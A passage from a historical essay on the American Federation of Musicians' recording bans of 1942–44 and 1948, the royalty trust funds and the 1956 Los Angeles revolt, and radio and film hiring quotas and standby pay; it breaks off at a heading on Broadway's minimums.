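Decca was the first large company to give in. It was the smallest of the three, had the weakest back catalog, and, unlike the other two, had no radio network behind it. By September 1943 it had little left to release and needed new recordings to sell, whatever the state of its finances. The music writer Marc Myers tells Chung that the company was close to bankruptcy, but that is hard to reconcile with the success of Crosby's "White Christmas," which Decca released in 1942 and which became the best-selling single of all time.

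DownBeat dates the announcement of a full agreement to September 8, while International Musician's *Synopsis of the Recording Controversy* (1944) says the two sides signed the contract on September 30. Decca accepted the fee, which came to about 1 percent of the retail price on ordinary records. Capitol, which had opened only in 1942 and had hardly any old recordings to reissue, followed in October.

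Before these settlements, when nobody could record, RCA Victor and Columbia lost sales, but neither gained an advantage over the other. Once Decca could record again, it could take their customers with every new song. Time reported in October 1944 that RCA Victor and Columbia made two-thirds of the country's records. If the three companies together had about 90 percent, Decca's share was somewhat less than a quarter, enough to make it a dangerous competitor.

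Dozens of small companies also signed, and by August 1944 the union had 105 contracts. Many of the companies were new. Most of the famous bandleaders had exclusive contracts with RCA Victor and Columbia, so the new companies recorded gospel, polka, country music and little-known jazz players. In February 1944 Apollo Records recorded the saxophonist Coleman Hawkins with Dizzy Gillespie and Max Roach. Chung calls this the first commercial recording of bebop, a fast new style of jazz.

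Writers often complain that the ban kept early bebop off records, and DownBeat calls this the real damage. The jazz historian Scott DeVeaux, cited in Indiana Public Media's *The 1942 Recording Ban and Today*, replies that companies were short of shellac and very unlikely to have recorded it anyway. His *Bebop and the Recording Industry* (1988) instead emphasizes the many independent companies that arose after the first settlements and made it easier for bebop to reach the public.

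University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, a textbook chapter, makes a related mistake in saying that bebop musicians got onto independent labels by evading the union. Most of them had no need to. Phil Schaap Jazz's *Coleman Hawkins 1943-44 Recordings* points out that small companies had accepted the union's terms before the big ones did. Those companies' records were evidence that the union's strategy of signing one company at a time was working.

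### The War Labor Board and the President

RCA Victor and Columbia kept waiting for the government. The case had gone to the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, and the Board took jurisdiction in July 1943. The union argued that the Board had no authority because there was no labor dispute, although it had won the antitrust case by arguing that there was one. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars 2016), an account by a lawyer for Local 802 in the Local's magazine, attributes the reversal to "crafty lawyering."

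The Board's three-man panel recommended in March 1944 that the musicians return to work and that the companies pay no royalty. Its labor member dissented. In June the full Board voted eight to four to order the musicians back to work, but it rejected the panel's view of the royalty and told the two sides to begin negotiating at once over how much the companies should contribute to a fund.

By then the companies had lost the argument over principle, even with a body that had ruled against the ban. Petrillo still refused to obey the ruling. More than a hundred companies had accepted his terms, and he would not offer better terms to those that had held out longest. If he had, Decca would surely have asked for the same.

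In August the Board passed the case to Fred Vinson, the Director of Economic Stabilization, to enforce its order. Vinson met the union's leaders but made no progress. On October 2 he met them again at the White House, this time with James Byrnes, the Director of War Mobilization. Two days later Roosevelt sent Petrillo a telegram asking him to comply, telling him that "what you regard as your loss will be your country's gain," as quoted in University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*.

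Petrillo had said publicly, and repeated to the Senate, that he would lift the ban if the President asked him to. He broke that promise on October 10, 1944, when the union's board turned Roosevelt down. His excuse was that he had made the promise before any company had signed. He later told the trade journalist Floyd Stone that giving in "would have benefited the companies commercially, and that's all," which was a fair description of the situation at the time.

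Roosevelt had weakened his own position by saying in the telegram that he would not seize the industry, because the ban was not unduly hampering the war effort. He said he would look into the law, and then did nothing more. Time reported Republican complaints that he had sent troops to remove stubborn employers but was humble before a labor boss. The presidential election was weeks away, which may have made him less willing to fight a union. A shortage of dance records was also a poor reason to use emergency war powers.

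On November 9, an official at one of the companies telephoned Petrillo in Chicago and asked him to come to New York. RCA Victor, Columbia and NBC's transcription division signed on November 11, just over 27 months after the ban began. RCA Victor was recording again the next afternoon, and Columbia started six hours later.

The companies blamed the federal government. Columbia's president, Edward Wallerstein, cited its "unwillingness or incapacity to enforce its orders" (Stone, 1944, *Victorious Caesar Petrillo Talks; Hollywood Waits*). James Murray of RCA Victor said the company had to pay the union or abandon the record business.

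Murray's explanation is more revealing, because the government's weakness would not have mattered if the two companies could have held out. Shellac quotas had risen substantially, and Decca was recording almost all the new songs. The violinist Jascha Heifetz had left RCA Victor after a long exclusive association and signed with Decca, and the bandleader Tommy Dorsey was reportedly talking to Decca too. Besides the expense of missing a season's hits, the two companies risked losing their best artists, which could have damaged them for years.

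The companies resisted a fee of about 1 percent for so long mainly because they feared the union would use it as a precedent to demand similar payments from their parent companies' radio networks. Other unions were interested in such payments too. Stone reports that the union representing Hollywood's stagehands had asked producers in March 1944 for 5 percent of its members' studio payroll, and that the cartoonists' union wanted 20 percent of Disney's rentals from reissued films. The cartoonists' lawyer said that Petrillo's victory made their claim more plausible.

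The ban was less successful by the standard Petrillo had set at the Senate hearing. He had wanted radio stations to employ more musicians, but the settlement neither required them to hire anyone nor raised the price they paid for records. Leiter considers the fund an impressive victory but points out that to get it, the union gave up one of its major objectives, stopping stations from broadcasting records.

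### Who bore the cost

Almost all of the union's 138,000 members obeyed the ban, partly because most of them lost no wages by it. Few earned a living from recording, and members could still play in clubs, at dances and on the radio. Some could also expect work from the fund if the union won.

Weber had feared in 1928 that the film companies would respond to a ban by hiring the best studio players away from the union. Petrillo avoided this by not banning film recording. He said that about 300 musicians in Hollywood played the music for the whole country's theaters. They had the steadiest recording work and would have been the easiest to buy off, and they kept their jobs throughout. Musicians who made phonograph records usually depended on live engagements for most of their income, so expulsion from the union was a much stronger threat to them.

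The cost fell on a small group of musicians, and Petrillo was frank about using them. When a senator pointed out that records helped the bandleader Paul Whiteman, Petrillo answered that the union wanted to use Whiteman "as a club to put some of our unemployed people to work." Duke Ellington, Count Basie and Benny Goodman could not make commercial records for more than two years, at the height of their popularity. They could still tour and broadcast, so they kept some income, but they could never recover the money a hit record might have earned them in 1943. An ordinary player lost less. The 1946 pay scale implies that a three-hour session had paid about $30 under the wartime contracts.

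Symphony players had the best reason to complain about the ban. The union admitted that their records did not displace live musicians, and the leading orchestras asked for an exemption because they relied heavily on recording income. The union refused, but in 1943 it paid more than $100,000 in wages for nearly 80 free concerts by 20 symphony orchestras, a project Roosevelt had suggested. Some members objected that the money should have gone to unemployed musicians. According to Leiter, the orchestras and bandleaders complained very little about the ban, though DownBeat describes musicians and singers under exclusive contracts as infuriated.

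These contracts made the strike's burden arbitrary. After September 1943 a musician signed to Decca could record, while an equally loyal member signed to RCA Victor had to wait another 13 months. Petrillo told Stone that the strike would have been shorter without the contracts, because the stars would have left for companies that had settled. He therefore insisted on a new clause in the November 1944 agreements that let RCA Victor or Columbia artists record for any company with a union contract if the AFM struck their own company again.

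### The ban of 1948

All the contracts ran until December 31, 1947. Earlier that year Congress had passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which prevented the union from renewing a fund that it alone controlled. Petrillo had warned that musicians would stop recording if Congress interfered with the royalties. "Now Congressmen, make a law to make us go to work," he said. At the end of October he told the companies that the AFM would not renew their contracts and that its members would never record for them again.

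The new law explains the timing of the second ban much better than the growth of network television, which Mars links to the ban, or the jukeboxes, disc jockeys and wired music that Petrillo himself talked about. The old contracts had brought the union a steadily growing income, and it had little reason to end them while it could legally keep collecting.

The companies were much better prepared this time because they had been through a ban before and had two months' formal notice, compared with about five weeks in 1942. When recording stopped on January 1, 1948, the large companies had enough new material for several years, though it could not include songs written later. Leiter says they had accumulated so much that they would have lost money if the ban had ended immediately. Smaller companies had no such reserves, so the second ban threatened them most, although the first had helped them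 grow at the expense of RCA Victor and Columbia.

Petrillo also gave up the tactic that had worked in 1943. He had beaten RCA Victor and Columbia by signing with their competitors, but in 1948 he declared that the union would not work for any company. The new law would have prevented him from offering the small companies the old contract anyway. So no company could sign separately, as Decca had, and the clause that freed artists to move to a rival was useless because they had no rival to record for.

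The alternatives to AFM recordings also improved. Musicians' unions in Britain, Mexico, Cuba, Chile and South Africa supported the ban, but imports still grew throughout the year, as did bootlegging. Stations that employed musicians could not use bootleg records, but stations without musicians could play them without fear of a walkout. Some people in the industry talked of offering musicians long-term contracts so that they could afford to be expelled from the union. Such contracts could not have attracted the leading bands, but they might have drawn enough good players to weaken the ban.

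The union considered making records itself, and its 1947 convention had authorized Petrillo to try, but the union dropped the idea. As the country's only producer of instrumental records, the AFM would almost certainly have violated the antitrust laws.

Petrillo relaxed the ban in February to let the networks record some shows for a single broadcast, but he would not negotiate a general settlement until September. Transcription companies had meanwhile complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the ban was an illegal boycott, and there was a real possibility that Congress would act again. The Board's New York director rejected the complaint in December, too late to affect the bargaining much. The two sides signed on December 14, after government lawyers had approved a fund run by an independent trustee.

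| | 1942–1944 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 months for Decca, just over 27 for RCA Victor and Columbia | 11½ months |
| Large companies' stock of new recordings | About six months | Several years, apart from new songs |
| Imports and bootlegs | Few | Growing throughout the ban |
| First large company to settle | Decca, more than a year before the others | No early settlement |
| Result | Royalty paid into a fund that the union controlled | Royalty continued, but an independent trustee controlled the fund |

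The 1948 ban was shorter than the first national ban and won less. In 1944 the union won a royalty that no record company had paid before. In 1948 its members went almost a year without recording work to keep that royalty in a form the law allowed, and the union had to give up control of the money. The media scholar Tim Anderson told Chung that Petrillo won only "temporarily" and was admitting by 1948 that the industry had taken the lead. That is a little harsh on the second settlement, since the royalty survived a law that could have ended it. But the new agreement, which ran through 1953, left recording musicians' pay at the 1946 scale.

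## Royalty trust funds: who paid, who was paid and who objected

The record companies that settled with the AFM in 1943 and 1944 agreed to pay a royalty on each record made with union musicians. The money went into the Recording and Transcription Fund, which the union controlled. About 600 companies eventually signed. The union spent the money on free public concerts by its members, most of whom had probably never made a record. The musicians who had made the records got their session fee but no special share of the royalty, and by 1956 some of the best of them were openly rebelling.

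### From a record sold to a free concert

The royalty rose with the price of the record, as Leiter explains:

| What the company sold | What it paid into the fund |
|---|---|
| 35-cent record | A quarter of a cent |
| $2 record | 5 cents |
| Record costing more than $2 | 2.5 percent of the selling price |
| Library transcriptions, which stations rented | 3 percent of the gross revenue |
| Transcription made for a single broadcast | Nothing |

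The Music Performance Trust Fund, which later replaced the union's fund, puts the royalty at 2.5 percent of sales in its 2022 history. In Leiter's schedule, the royalty was that high only on expensive records, and it was 0.7 percent on a 35-cent record.

The money accumulated for more than three years. Petrillo and the presidents of three Locals drew up a spending plan at the end of 1946, and it took effect in February 1947. In the first allocation, each Local received $10.43 for every member in good standing, except that the three largest Locals received $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. A Local with 20,000 members under that formula would have received $82,150, or $4.11 per member. The big cities, where musicians made most of the records, therefore received the least per member. Locals hired their own members for the concerts, and the national office had to approve each program.

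By the end of 1947 the companies had paid in more than $4.5 million, or about $1.1 million a year. Receipts rose every year, partly because people were buying more of the expensive records that carried a higher royalty. Between 1947 and 1950 the union spent nearly all the money, about $1.5 million a year, on almost 19,000 performances in veterans' hospitals, public schools and similar places. Teenage dances were the most common type of performance, and symphony concerts were the least common.

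Leiter's count of the jobs this created is misprinted as "450,00." He must mean 450,000, or about $10 a job, because 45,000 would mean $100 a job, more than twice what a musician earned for a recording session.

A company that sold a million copies of a 35-cent record paid $2,500 into the fund. The union could spend up to 5 percent of that on administration, which left at least $2,375 for performances. An average performance cost about $237 and employed about 24 musicians, so this was enough for about ten performances, or 240 one-evening jobs. A $2 record with the same sales would have paid for about 200 performances. The musicians who played on either record would have earned about $30 each for a wartime session, regardless of sales.

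Many people outside music disliked the arrangement because they thought other unions would demand the same. Their fears grew when John L. Lewis won a welfare fund for coal miners. The AFM replied that a record could replace a band again and again, whereas people can burn a piece of coal only once and miners do not put themselves out of work by digging it.

Some members complained that Locals gave the jobs to favorites and passed over the unemployed. Leiter thinks many of these critics were simply disgruntled, but the allocation formula did not account for unemployment. A Local received as much for a government clerk who played on Saturdays as for a violinist who had lost his theater job.

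### A fund for the public

The union could not renew this fund after 1947 because section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act let employers pay into a welfare fund only if they shared control of it equally with the union and the money benefited their own employees. Petrillo did not want the companies to have any say in the fund, and he thought it would lose most of its value to the AFM if it could help only the musicians who made records. The Music Performance Trust Fund blames the 1948 recording ban on the companies' refusal to look for a lawful alternative, while Leiter says Petrillo refused to change the terms.

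The agreement that ended the ban avoided the second condition by making the public the beneficiary. Companies would pay their royalties to a new Music Performance Trust Fund, and an independent trustee would use the money to hire instrumentalists, union members or not, for free concerts. The royalty ranged from 1 percent on records priced under $1 to 2.5 percent on those over $2. Government lawyers approved the plan because the union would neither appoint the trustee nor be represented by him.

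The companies chose the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, although the union also thought well of him. He ran the fund until 1970, according to Wolf's *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts*. Rosenbaum was generally satisfied with how the union had run its earlier fund and modeled the new one on it. The union lost legal control of the money but kept much of its practical role, because its locals continued to receive allocations and arrange concerts.

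Later contracts gave the companies much power over the trustee. Under the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2017), a committee of company representatives could dismiss him for any reason and choose his successor. Union representatives could attend the committee's meetings but not vote. But the trustee could not pay for a concert until the union confirmed in writing that the musicians had played or had a contract to play. He also had to plan to spend at least 90 percent of the uncommitted money each year, which kept him from building up a large reserve.

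Variety (1958) published the fund's allocations for its first decade:

| Year | Allocation | Year | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $900,000 | 1955 | $2,300,000 |
| 1951 | $1,400,000 | 1956 | $2,800,000 |
| 1952 | $1,700,000 | 1957 | $3,900,000 |
| 1953 | $1,950,000 | 1958 | $4,485,000 |
| 1954 | $2,200,000 | 1959 | $6,225,000 |

The trust's allocations rose almost sevenfold between 1950 and 1959. Variety attributed the growth to rising record sales, but these only doubled, from about $150 million in 1948 to $320 million in 1957. Part of the early growth probably came from the new trust building up its income after a slow start. Much of the later growth came from money that would otherwise have gone to recording musicians.

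### What the money was worth

The fund was worth very little to an ordinary member. The 1959 allocation came to about $24 for each of the union's 260,000 members. According to a Reader's Digest article, $2,080,000 went to 179,000 people in 654 areas in 1955, an average of $11.60 each.

The union-run fund spent about $84 a year for each of the 17,900 theater jobs lost between 1926 and 1934, and the 1959 allocation came to $348 for each. The 1959 allocation would have replaced only about 11 percent of a pit musician's old pay of $60 a week, before adjusting for three decades of inflation. The whole allocation would have covered the old theater payroll of about $1 million a week for six weeks.

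The fund did not provide steady work either. At $10 a night, a musician needed six concerts a week to earn what a pit job had paid. All 450,000 engagements, at six a week per musician, could have kept about 480 musicians employed from 1947 to 1950. The union spread the work much more widely, so most players got an occasional evening's pay, and very few could have lived on it. The American Federation of Musicians describes the fund as the largest single employer of live musicians in the world when it began paying out in 1947, which may well be true of the number of people it hired.

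### The raises that musicians did not receive

The royalty mattered much more to the small group whose records paid for it. By 1954, the basic pay for a three-hour recording session had been $41.25 since October 1946. Burlingame (1997) writes in *For the Record* that the union negotiated a 10 percent raise that year and sent all of it to the trust fund. His book is openly partisan, since the recording musicians' own association published it. But the union also reports in its own history that it won larger payments to the fund in the mid-1950s without raising session pay. The diverted raises eventually reached 21 percent, or almost $9 a session.

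Film musicians had been receiving $25 each when a studio sold a film whose score they had played on to television. In June 1955 Petrillo and the union's board told the studios to send that money to the trust fund instead. By one estimate Los Angeles musicians lost $2.5 million in nine months, but that would require 100,000 separate payments, so the estimate looks high.

Musicians lost even more work because of the union's policy on television scores. Under a 1951 agreement, a producer who wanted to record music for a filmed television show had to pay 5 percent of the show's budget into the fund. On a $50,000 show this came to $2,500, enough to hire 60 musicians for a three-hour session at the phonograph scale. The producer owed it before hiring anyone, and again for each rerun. A few producers paid, including those of *I Love Lucy* and *Dragnet*. Most built libraries of reusable music, which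 they recorded in England, Germany or Mexico. By 1955 four-fifths of filmed shows used such music.

Record companies could not avoid their royalty so easily. People bought records for a particular band or singer, but few cared who played the background music in a television drama, so producers could use a foreign orchestra instead. The television levy was also far larger relative to musicians' pay. According to Variety, the television levy's income fell from roughly $700,000 in 1953 to $168,600 in 1956 and $39,100 in 1957. The proposed levy on synthetic performers (AI-generated performers who do not copy any identifiable person) could lose its income in the same way if producers can easily create such performers outside the union's reach.

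### A revolt in Los Angeles

Opposition centered on Local 47 in Los Angeles, the union's second-largest branch. The local's vice president, Cecil Read, was one of the best-paid trumpet players in Hollywood. The local voted in September 1955 to appeal against the diversion of the film payments, and Read took its case to Petrillo and the national board in January 1956. As Read remembered it, Petrillo pounded the table and said, "I would kill before I would let anyone touch that fund," then added that he was not a killing man.

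On February 27, 1956, about 2,800 members met at the Hollywood Palladium, removed the Local's president for siding with Petrillo, and put Read in his place. Read described the $14 million trust fund as Petrillo's "personal political slush fund." The trust had allocated a little over $13 million since 1950, so Read's figure probably included money already spent.

His accusation was partly fair. Rosenbaum, not Petrillo, controlled the money and distributed it under a government-approved trust agreement. But hundreds of small Locals received a share, and their delegates could outvote those from the big cities and keep Petrillo in office. Justin Gordon, a saxophonist who joined the revolt, claimed that Locals sometimes handed out the money without holding a concert.

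The union appointed Arthur Goldberg, a labor lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, to examine the charges against the rebels. He recommended expelling Read, and found that Read and ten others "did conspire illegally," Variety (1956) reported. The union's convention upheld the expulsions in June. The rebels raised money for their defense by passing an envelope around at recording sessions. Each player usually gave a dollar, though Frank Sinatra once put in a hundred-dollar bill. They collected $260,000 in all.

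### Who had earned the royalty

Petrillo told the 1956 convention that the fund had established a new principle, "givin' money to the non-employed." He argued that recordings had taken work from live musicians while making some studio players very comfortable, so money from the studio players' records should help those who had lost work. To win the royalty, the studio players had also needed the rest of the union to refuse to replace them during the bans.

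The rebels could answer that recording musicians had given up the most during the bans and had also done the work that later earned the royalty. Alto saxophonist Phil Sobel told Petrillo to his face that he did not want to pay the fund "before I get it for my family."

They also objected strongly to how the fund spent its money. By 1956 a violinist who had lost a theater job in 1930 had been out of the pit for 26 years, and many of the people playing at the free concerts had never worked in one. Burlingame says the delegates who cheered Petrillo were mostly dentists, merchants and machinists who played occasionally. He had reason to exaggerate, but even by the union's account many of its members did not live entirely by music. The law made it difficult to target the money better, since the trust had to serve the public and could not simply pay benefits to unemployed musicians.

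Solidarity is a better argument for the original royalty than for what the union did in 1954 and 1955. The companies had paid the original royalty on top of musicians' wages, whereas the union later openly diverted recording musicians' raise into the fund. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a record company cares about the total cost of a record, and session pay stayed the same for eight years while royalty payments grew. Recording musicians may therefore have been paying for part of the fund long before 1954.

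### The Guild and the Special Payments Fund

The rebels filed four lawsuits against the union, seeking more than $15 million. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) gives the same figures. The trust fund's allocations reached new highs in 1958 and 1959, so Burlingame's claim that the suits effectively stopped reuse and royalty payments to the fund cannot be entirely right. By September 1958 the fund faced nine suits, including some in which stockholders of the major record companies argued that the royalty itself violated the Taft-Hartley Act. The rebels' four suits ended in settlements of about $3.5 million, less than a quarter of what they had sought.

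They got much more by forming a rival union. In February 1958 contract talks with the film studios broke down and the AFM called a strike, which took 300 staff musicians out of the studio orchestras. A month later Read and his supporters founded the Musicians Guild of America. The National Labor Relations Board held an election in July to decide which union would represent musicians at the major studios, and the Guild won 580 to 484. Petrillo's support among small Locals didn't help him in this election, because only about 1,400 studio musicians could vote.

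The Guild quickly settled the strike. Its contract dropped the 5 percent television levy and required at least one live recording session for every 13 episodes of a filmed series. The AFM complained that the Guild had given up reuse payments and abolished the studios' staff orchestras. Ted Nash, one of the Guild's founders, later admitted that the orchestras "had to go" and that this made the Guild many enemies. The orchestras had provided some of the steadiest jobs left in music, and freelance work replaced them. Marl Young, a pianist who had supported the AFM, said decades later that employers "can just murder you" when a union splits, and the Guild's concessions are a good example.

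The AFM had begun to change before it lost the election. Petrillo announced his retirement in May 1958. Motion Picture Daily (1958) reported that in June the union agreed with the television producer MCA to turn about $800,000 owed to the trust fund into wages for musicians. MCA matched the amount, bringing the total for live scoring to about $1.6 million over three to five years.

Petrillo's successor, Herman Kenin, ended the television levy, returned the diverted raises to the players and started a pension plan for freelance musicians. By about 1960 foreign recordings had nearly disappeared from American television scores. This suggests the levy had driven the work abroad, although the new contracts' requirement for some live sessions may also have contributed to the change.

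In September 1960 the AFM won back the right to represent film studio musicians by 473 votes to 408. The Guild still had contracts with some television producers and record companies, but it could not expand. When its leaders spent two weeks recruiting in New York in 1961, only a handful of players joined. During their visit the AFM's chief lawyer asked to meet them, and the two sides began to negotiate.

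Kenin put the terms in a letter that September. He agreed to seek a change in the record contracts so that half the royalty would go to the musicians who made the records. Musicians would also be able to vote on their own contracts, and the union would readmit everyone it had expelled for supporting the Guild. The Guild then dissolved.

The players' half went into the Special Payments Fund. The fund seems to have applied to records made from 1964 on, since later contracts treat earlier records separately. Each August it sends recording musicians a check based on the union sessions they played over the previous five years. A violinist who played on a flop therefore receives as much as one who did the same amount of work on a hit.

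Local 802 AFM's *Internet Downloads Test Music Industry* explains that record companies paid about three cents for each CD or cassette after the first 50,000. A CD that sold a million copies would have brought the fund $28,500 for recording musicians in general. By the Local's rough guide for 2007, a musician with $10,000 in session work would receive $200. The fund missed potential income because nonunion record companies such as Zomba/Jive, which released records by Britney Spears and 'N Sync, did not have to contribute.

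The recording musicians won half of the royalty, but they still pooled it. They had objected to sharing with several hundred thousand union members, most of whom no longer had a claim on that half.

### CDs, streaming and pensions

The Music Performance Trust Fund distributed most of its money after the revolt. HITS Daily Double's *MPTF Turns 75* puts the total since 1948 at roughly $620 million. Allocations from 1950 to 1959 totaled only $28 million, so the average over the next 64 years must have been more than $9 million a year. Recent grants have been much smaller, so the best years were probably well above that average. In 2004, the fund paid musicians $10 million for 11,000 performances, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*.

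The companies' payments per record fell sharply after 1948. That year they agreed to pay 2.5 percent of the price of records costing more than $2. Giving half to the recording musicians would have left 1.25 percent, but by 2017 the rate was 0.20475 percent. The companies also owed nothing on any part of a CD's retail price above $10.98, so the most they paid on an ordinary CD was 2.2 cents, compared with 27 cents at the 1948 rate. They paid nothing on singles sold after February 1996 or on pre-1964 records sold after January 2002.

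Falling CD sales then reduced both funds' income. Local 802 AFM's *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009) warned recording musicians to expect smaller Special Payments checks that year, even if they had worked as much as before. In May 2021 the Music Performance Trust Fund (2021) announced $2.2 million in grants for the year, which it called a significant increase.

Under the 2017 contract, the pension fund had first claim on the new money from streaming. The major record companies together owed it up to $5 million from streaming in 2017, a limit that rose to $6 million in 2019. If a company owed more than its share of that amount, two-thirds of the excess went to the Special Payments Fund and one-third to the Music Performance Trust Fund. The companies also promised these two funds a fixed $700,000 a year, divided in the same proportions.

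The contract in force until July 2026 likewise favored people who had worked under union contracts. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026), smaller companies' streaming payments generally went to the pension fund, and download payments went to the Special Payments Fund. The trust fund for free concerts still received money from physical records. Employers in the United States also had to contribute 14.09 percent of session wages to the pension fund, compared with the 2 or 3 percent typical when the plan began. Part of that contribution was meant to repair the fund's finances, which were officially in critical condition in 2025.

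The trust fund recovered somewhat, even though it received the smallest share of streaming money. *MPTF's Extraordinary Year*, by the Music Performance Trust Fund, credits the 2017 agreement for the growth in the fund's grants. It also says the fund was bringing its grants into line with its income, so grants may have grown faster than income.

| Year to April | Grants | Performances |
|---|---|---|
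| 2022 | $2.5 million | |
| 2023 | $3.7 million | 4,040 |
| 2024 | $4.7 million | 4,824 |
| 2025 | $4.6 million | 4,728 |

The performance counts for 2023 and 2024 come from the Music Performance Trust Fund's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2025). In the latest year, the average grant was about $970 per performance, roughly the combined pay of two musicians for a three-hour recording session at the 2026 scale. Local sponsors often paid the rest of a concert's cost. The fund spent about $1.2 million, or 21 percent of its total spending, on salaries and other non-grant expenses. The contracts of the 1940s had limited administration to 5 percent, although the fund then had far more to spend on concerts relative to its staff.

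The trustee said that income from record companies had barely changed from the year before and expected it to stay stable. Three companies supplied about 97 percent of it, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025).

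## Hiring quotas and standby pay on radio and in theaters

Hiring rules gave musicians steadier work than the trust funds, which paid many musicians for an occasional evening, but the rules helped far fewer people. Employers who wanted to use machines bore the cost directly. Critics called three different rules featherbedding: a minimum number of players, a minimum yearly spend on musicians with no set number of players, and standby pay for musicians who did not perform.

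Suppose a radio station pays six musicians $60 a week each and could replace them with recordings that cost $30 a week. With no rule, switching would cut its weekly music bill from $360 to $30. If its contract requires six musicians, it still owes them $360, so recordings would only add $30. A contract that requires it to spend at least $360 a week on musicians also removes the saving. But if the wage rises to $90, the station can meet that spending minimum with four musicians and cut two jobs, whereas the six-musician requirement would keep all six and raise their total pay to $540.

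Standby pay works like a tax on recorded music. If the station owes two standbys $60 each whenever it plays recordings, the recordings cost $150 a week and it still saves $210 by dismissing the band. The saving disappears only if it must pay six standbys. The station could also avoid standby pay by broadcasting talk instead of music, but that would not reduce what it owes under either kind of minimum. Standby pay also leaves the musicians idle, whereas a station that has to pay six players anyway has good reason to put them on the air.

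The AFM's Locals generally preferred to require a minimum number of players. Where they feared that a court would object, Leiter explains, they sometimes bargained for a total sum or offered sliding wage scales that encouraged employers to hire more players.

### The radio quotas of 1937 and 1938

In the summer of 1937 Weber demanded that every radio station using records hire a number of musicians acceptable to the union. He threatened a radio strike and a recording ban, but most stations had no musicians who could strike. Broadcasting (1950) recalled that the union also threatened to withhold network shows, which filled much of a small station's day, from any station that refused. Broadcasting (1937) reported that the networks said they could not make commitments for their affiliates, the independently owned stations that carried their programs.

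After 14 weeks of talks, the two sides agreed on a minimum amount to be spent on musicians. The networks and their affiliates had been paying musicians $3.5 million a year, and they promised another $2 million for staff musicians. The networks' own key stations were to provide a quarter of the increase. Under the settlement, printed in Variety (1938), the affiliates had to add at least $1.5 million and bring their total above $3 million. This roughly doubled the affiliates' spending and raised the key stations' by about a quarter.

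At the old theater wage of $60 a week, $2 million would have employed about 640 musicians for a year. That was about three times the number of film studio jobs when sound arrived, but less than 4 percent of the theater jobs lost between 1926 and 1934.

No station's contract took effect until substantially all of the stations had signed, so none had to bear the cost while its competitors avoided it. Radio Daily reported that 248 of the 273 independently owned affiliates had signed by the time the two sides exchanged contracts in early 1938. In return, the union let these stations send and receive network programs. Each station chose its own instruments and music. Under the standard terms in Variety (1938), a station could dismiss a player but still had to spend its full quota.

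In 1938, stations without a network accepted a formula for spending on musicians. Each had to spend 5.5 percent of its 1937 time sales (the money advertisers paid for airtime) above $15,000. Stations with incomes of $20,000 or less owed nothing. A station with $60,000 in sales owed 5.5 percent of $45,000, or $2,475 a year. A musician at $60 a week earned $3,120 a year, so the station's quota would have paid one player for about 41 weeks. A station needed sales of nearly $72,000 to owe one full year's wage and nearly $300,000 to owe enough for a five-piece band. The band leader's salary also counted toward the quota.

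These obligations were small, and a strong Local could do much better on its own. In September 1938 the Philadelphia Local picketed station WPEN for a quota of $30,853 (Variety, 1938). Under the national formula, a station would have owed that much only with sales of about $576,000. But the Local was asking for about $10,000 less than WPEN had spent the year before, so a modest national standard may have weakened the Locals that had already won more.

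The clearest evidence that the quotas created jobs comes from New Orleans, where station WWL had operated under the new agreement since January 1938. Two competing stations would not sign, and in June WWL dismissed its 12 staff musicians. It then rehired six and returned to its earlier terms, according to Broadcasting's *AFM Winding Up Radio-Music Accord* (1938). The quota had apparently doubled the staff at this one station. The New Orleans Local wanted the union to retaliate by withholding musicians from NBC programs that the two holdouts carried. Weber persuaded the convention not to, warning that one false step could destroy the year's gains.

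### Why the quotas lapsed

The national agreements ran for two years and lapsed in January 1940 because the Justice Department advised that they were illegal. The department's antitrust complaint in *United States v. American Federation of Musicians* (N.D. Ill. 1942) indicates what it objected to, accusing the union of making networks boycott affiliates that refused to hire unnecessary standby musicians. The union had used much the same threat to get the quotas in 1937.

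The government lost that case because the judge considered the matter a labor dispute. His ruling did not establish that the quotas were lawful, but it suggests that the broadcasters could have renewed them with less risk than they feared, though most presumably had little desire to test this.

Some Locals tried to keep the quotas through separate contracts. NAB (1940) reported that KSTP in St. Paul refused to promise to spend as much on musicians each year as before, and its musicians went on strike. WRVA in Richmond refused too, although it was already paying its orchestra more than the old quota required, so it must have objected to the commitment rather than the expense. When NBC and CBS would not stop supplying the two stations with dance music, the union withdrew the famous bands from both networks.

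Leiter reports, without giving figures, that the number of staff musicians declined after 1940 even though the number of stations rose. The networks may explain part of the decline, since they supplied more of the country's music than a local orchestra could. But together with WWL's experience, the decline makes it likely that many stations had hired musicians only because they had to.

### Paying musicians to stand by

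Meanwhile, starting in 1937, Petrillo pressed Chicago's radio stations to employ union members whenever they played recorded music, either as standbys or as "platter turners," who put the records on the turntable. He extended the practice across the country after he became the union's national president. By 1944 some 2,000 musicians held such jobs, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, though that number may include staff players who did perform. At $60 a week, 2,000 full-time standbys would have cost $6.2 million a year, more than the networks and affiliates had agreed to spend on all their musicians in 1937.

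In 1945 Petrillo went further and barred AFM members from playing on television, or on programs that a station broadcast on both AM and FM, unless the station also hired standbys. A station that broadcast one orchestra on both would have had to pay musicians who added nothing to either broadcast. FM had few listeners and so brought in little money to pay them, and it had not put any pit orchestra out of work.

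Standby pay was very hard to defend in public because standby musicians didn't play, so the union couldn't say, as it could of quotas, that listeners got live music. Newspaper printers had the same difficulty with their rule that publishers pay them to set type that nobody used. Congress prohibited radio standby payments in the Lea Act of 1946, although the Supreme Court was later more tolerant of local theater orchestras in the Gamble case. *A Study of Some of the Policies and Practices* (Talbott, 1961) found that the AFM had given up nearly all its restrictions on broadcast programming by 1948.

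Hollywood accepted minimums with much less trouble, probably because the studios had a use for the musicians. By 1946 MGM, Twentieth Century-Fox and Warner Brothers each had to employ 50 musicians by the year, Paramount 45, and four smaller studios 36 each, for a total of 339. Four groups of independent producers promised another 100 yearly jobs between them. In 1948 they replaced that promise with 35,000 hours of work a year, which came to less than seven hours a week for each of 100 musicians.

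### Broadway's minimums

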